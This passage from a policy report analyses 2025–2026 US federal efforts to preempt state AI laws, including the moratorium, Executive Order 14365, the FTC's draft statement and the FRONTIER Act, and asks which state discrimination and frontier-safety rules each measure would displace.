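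No known statement, draft or vote links the RAISE Act's success to S 1169's failure. This assessment would change if evidence emerged that Assembly leaders, or a group lobbying for both bills, had put one aside to save the other.

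## Would a federal law trade one kind of rule for the other?

A federal frontier law could remove present-harm rules more directly than any state legislature has, because one preemption clause can cancel existing laws in every state. Congress had not passed such a law by December 2026. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 came closest to a trade, offering federal duties on frontier developers in return for a bar on state laws about model development. The bar was worded loosely enough to cover some rules on hiring software, but the sponsors narrowed it in July. The Trump administration put the strongest federal pressure on state discrimination rules and offered no binding frontier rules in return.

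Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. Congress can list the state laws it displaces, which is called express preemption. If it doesn't, a court can still find that a state law conflicts with a federal one, which is called implied preemption. An express clause can set a ceiling, which stops states from going further than the federal rule, or a floor, which leaves stricter state rules in place.

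### The 2025 moratorium

The Republican budget package of 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, at first contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have stopped states from enforcing laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Supporters cut the term to five years, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision.

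The moratorium would have spared general civil rights statutes but blocked both Colorado's 2024 discrimination law and state frontier laws. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the moratorium would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing". It was not a trade, because it offered no federal frontier duties in exchange for the lost protections.

The effort continued after the vote. Hung (2026) argues in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that the debate revealed lasting pressure to centralise authority over AI. In November 2025, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Republican lawmakers were again circulating language against state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

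Republicans tried to put a block on state AI laws into the annual defence bill, then dropped it. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, called the measure "controversial", and describes a $150 million lobbying war over the issue. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a leading group on the states' side, drew on donors concerned with AI safety and defended state laws because it expected them to pass faster than federal ones. A blanket block would have blocked discrimination laws too, so donors worried about catastrophic risk helped to protect present-harm rules, whether or not they intended to.

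### The December 2025 order

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which used powers the administration already had. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order set up an AI Litigation Task Force under the attorney general whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. The order also threatened states' broadband money.

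The only state law the order singled out as harmful was a present-harm law, Colorado's 2024 law, on the ground that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. The order put no duties on the companies that build frontier models, and it came almost six months before the administration's first order on testing those models.

Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC and opposes the executive order, objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. His legal point is not controversial. The order can only threaten states with lawsuits and lost money. Colorado's legislature replaced its law before any court had ruled on the claims of xAI and the Justice Department.

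### The FTC's proposed statement

The December order also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comment on a draft policy statement. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the agency would use its power over unfair or deceptive practices to pursue companies that steer a system's output towards undisclosed aims, including ideological ones, rather than towards what users ask for or reasonably expect.

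The FTC (2026) applied this to Colorado, whose law in its view "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models". It concluded that federal law impliedly preempts such a state law wherever the two conflict. For a hiring tool, the argument runs as follows:

1. The tool's ranking of applicants is its accurate output.
2. The state law pushes the developer to change the ranking so that it does not disadvantage a protected group.
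3. Changing it without telling users deceives them and breaks federal law.
4. The company cannot obey both laws, so the federal one wins.

Each of the first three steps can be challenged. A tool that ranks women lower may be wrong about who would do the job well, and correcting it would then make it more accurate. Deception also depends on concealment, so an employer that buys a tool openly advertised as tested and corrected for bias has not been misled. A developer could therefore comply with both laws by disclosing the correction.

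The second step describes a law that no longer exists. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* quotes the FTC's complaint that Colorado makes companies avoid output that "might lead to disparate impacts". That fits the duty of reasonable care in the 2024 law, which the legislature had repealed in May. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that the disputed regulations were already gone, although PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reads the statement as aimed at the revised law. The revised law creates no new duty to prevent discrimination, so the FTC's objection applies to much less of it.

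In its comment on the draft, the ACLU (2026) pointed out that the state laws concern fields where federal and state law have long protected people against similar discrimination by humans. EPIC told the FTC that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement sets out how an agency interprets the law and does not bind courts. The FTC's statement could still discourage developers from correcting bias if they fear an FTC investigation more than a state one. It was still a proposal in late November.

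### Two Republican plans for Congress

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the framework would bar states from regulating AI development, which it treats as inherently interstate. States could still enforce general laws, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, and decide how their own agencies use AI.

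Under this framework, a rejected applicant could still sue under ordinary discrimination law. It is less clear whether a rule written specifically for AI, such as Colorado's duty to explain an automated decision, would survive, because the framework would also displace state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

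Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, took a different approach in her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. According to Reed Smith's *Federal AI activity and the growing tension over state preemption* (2026), the bill would preempt state laws only where they conflict with its provisions and would allow stronger state protections. Both plans came from Republicans who wanted a national standard, but they could have very different results for a state with a strict discrimination law.

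### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had supported the moratorium and had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded her to back the bill.

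The draft used the 10^26 compute threshold from the state frontier laws. Its main duties were:

- **Safety framework:** Large frontier developers would publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and review this every year.
- **Transparency report:** Every frontier developer would publish one with each new or substantially modified model.
- **Incident reports:** Frontier developers would report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone might imminently be killed or seriously hurt.
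- **Outside checks:** Within a year, and every six months after that, large developers would hire a licensed independent organisation to check their compliance and judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk enough.

Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation. The draft would also have given $100 million a year to the federal centre that tests models and made it a regulator outside NIST.

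It would have helped some individuals by requiring employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor. But Bullock notes that it had no child safety provisions, and neither he nor the Future of Privacy Forum describes any duty to prevent discrimination, including by hiring tools.

In return, for three years states could not have enforced any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The bar exempted generally applicable laws and laws on what happens after deployment, such as the distribution and use of AI systems. The federal duties applied only to frontier models, but the bar on state laws covered the development of any model. "Development" included setting training objectives, fine-tuning, and deciding before release whether a model meets safety or capability thresholds, all of which a company does when it fine-tunes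 a small model to rank CVs.

### Which state laws would fall?

The draft would clearly have displaced the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office also expected it to displace California's training-data disclosure law, AB 2013, and part of another transparency law.

Bullock thinks a court would go further. Congress has never used the phrase "specifically regulating" in a preemption clause, so he looked at how courts have read similar ones. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state rule on the use of a hiring tool could count as a rule on development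 if companies could comply only by retraining the model. He lists Colorado's SB 26-189 and some of California's privacy regulations on automated decisions among the measures the draft would almost certainly preempt.

That seems too sweeping for Colorado. Most of SB 26-189 applies to employers, lenders and landlords once a tool is in use. The part exposed to preemption is the developer's duty to document its product for customers. The Future of Privacy Forum is more cautious than Bullock. It expects the greatest effect on frontier laws and says the effect on laws that bind both developers and deployers is uncertain.

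The table compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. The July entries are based on the wording of the bill's section on state laws, which no court has interpreted.

| State law | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois | Would fall | Duties on transparency, audits and incident reports would fall; whistleblower protections would probably stand |
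| California AB 2013, on training data | Would probably fall | Would probably stand |
| Texas HB 149's bans on developing certain harmful systems | Would probably fall | Would probably stand |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers' documentation duty at risk; employers' duties would probably stand | Would stand |
| California's privacy regulations on automated decisions | Some parts at risk | Would stand |
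| State laws on children and chatbots | Uncertain | Would stand, under an express exception |
| Illinois HB 3773 and California SB 947, on employers' use of AI | Would probably stand | Would stand |
| General discrimination law | Would stand | Would stand |

The draft would therefore mainly have displaced frontier rules, but it also threatened present-harm rules meant to stop bias before a product reaches an employer. Colorado's legislature had just given up rules of this kind.

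### Arguments over the draft

Bullock, whose research concerns catastrophic risk, calls the draft's frontier provisions the best federal framework yet proposed. His main reason is that federal agencies can write detailed rules and states mostly cannot. Illinois's audit law, for example, requires auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards and lets the developer pay them, so auditors may compete to be the least demanding. The federal centre could license auditors, set minimum requirements and ban conflicts of interest. It could also set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, since Bullock writes that xAI complies with California's law by using a cursory document.

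Bullock also thinks the government needs a statute before the next emergency. His example is the June export controls on Anthropic, which barred foreign nationals from its Fable 5 model and so in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. He takes no view on whether the decision was right, but considers the improvised process a serious problem.

He still thought the draft would do more harm than good, because of the preemption clause. He was less concerned about the laws it would cancel than about those it would prevent in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when he expects the risks to be greater and harder to deny. He also criticized the draft's federal rules, which would protect whistleblowers only for reporting breaches of federal law and might let a developer ignore an auditor's advice.

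Bullock would accept a narrower trade, in which federal frontier laws replace only state frontier laws. He predicts that most of the AI safety community, and others such as child safety advocates, would then support the bill or stay neutral. This is one commentator's forecast, but it suggests that at least some advocates of frontier rules did not want to give up present-harm laws in exchange for federal frontier rules.

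House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports objections from industry, civil society and labour. Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, argued that preempting state laws would need bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

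The draft is the closest example of a documented trade in the American debate. According to Bullock, Trahan accepted broad preemption and Obernolte accepted real duties on developers. Bullock was not in the negotiations, and there is no sign that either sponsor set out to remove discrimination rules, which were at risk because the preemption clause covered every model.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four other members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, with three sponsors from each party. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents the bill as a uniform standard that avoids a patchwork of state rules. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with helping to improve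 the first draft.

It sorts companies by revenue and spending on AI. Large developers, with at least $1 billion in AI development spending and over $50 million in revenue over three years, must publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits. Only those with at least $10 billion in spending and over $5 billion in revenue need continuing assessment by a licensed organisation. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that no state frontier law provides. A provisional suspension could last up to 45 days, followed by renewable periods of 90 days.

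The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas of frontier AI regulation: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. It would expressly preserve general laws, protections for minors, states' own use of AI, and rules on deployers and users, including civil rights and privacy law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the targets. The bill is close to the one-for-one exchange Bullock had wanted.

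If a state required the maker of the CV-ranking tool to test it for bias before selling it, the June draft would probably have blocked that rule, because it treated testing before release as part of "development". The July bill would not, because bias in hiring is unrelated to catastrophic risk as the bill defines it. The exception for civil rights law would not protect the rule, since it covers duties on deployers and users but excludes duties on developers over training or evaluation. It would survive only because it falls outside the three listed areas, so an amendment that added to the list could block the rule.

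The July bill would take less power from states than the draft, but its section on state laws has no expiry date, whereas the draft's bar would have expired after three years. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) welcomed the revision but asked for major amendments.

### Where things stood in December 2026

| Measure | Effect on state present-harm laws | Status |
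|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Would have suspended most AI-specific ones | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 |
| Executive Order 14365 | Lawsuits and loss of broadband money | In force; cannot itself cancel a state law |
| White House framework | Would end those judged an undue burden | Recommendation to Congress |
| Blackburn's bill | Stronger state protections could remain | Not enacted |
| Great American AI Act | Some rules on developers at risk | Discussion draft |
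| FTC policy statement | Claims to displace laws like Colorado's of 2024 | Proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | Leaves them in place | Introduced; not enacted |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers in September. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but no quick way forward. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

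Democrats will control the House from January. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline that calls for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. That would preserve more state frontier rules than the July bill would, but it leaves open who would decide whether a state law is more protective. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that the president prefers light regulation and could veto any bill.

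The AI laboratories have wanted national rules for some time, but on different terms. In March 2025 OpenAI suggested to the White House that companies could voluntarily share their models with the government in exchange for relief from the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures. Few of those bills concerned frontier models, so this was a clearer offer to trade away present-harm rules than anything in the June draft, and the cooperation offered in return was not binding. In June 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the *New York Times* against the moratorium and asked for a federal transparency standard, which could then replace state laws. Both companies later supported Illinois's frontier law, so they have not made federal preemption a condition of accepting regulation.
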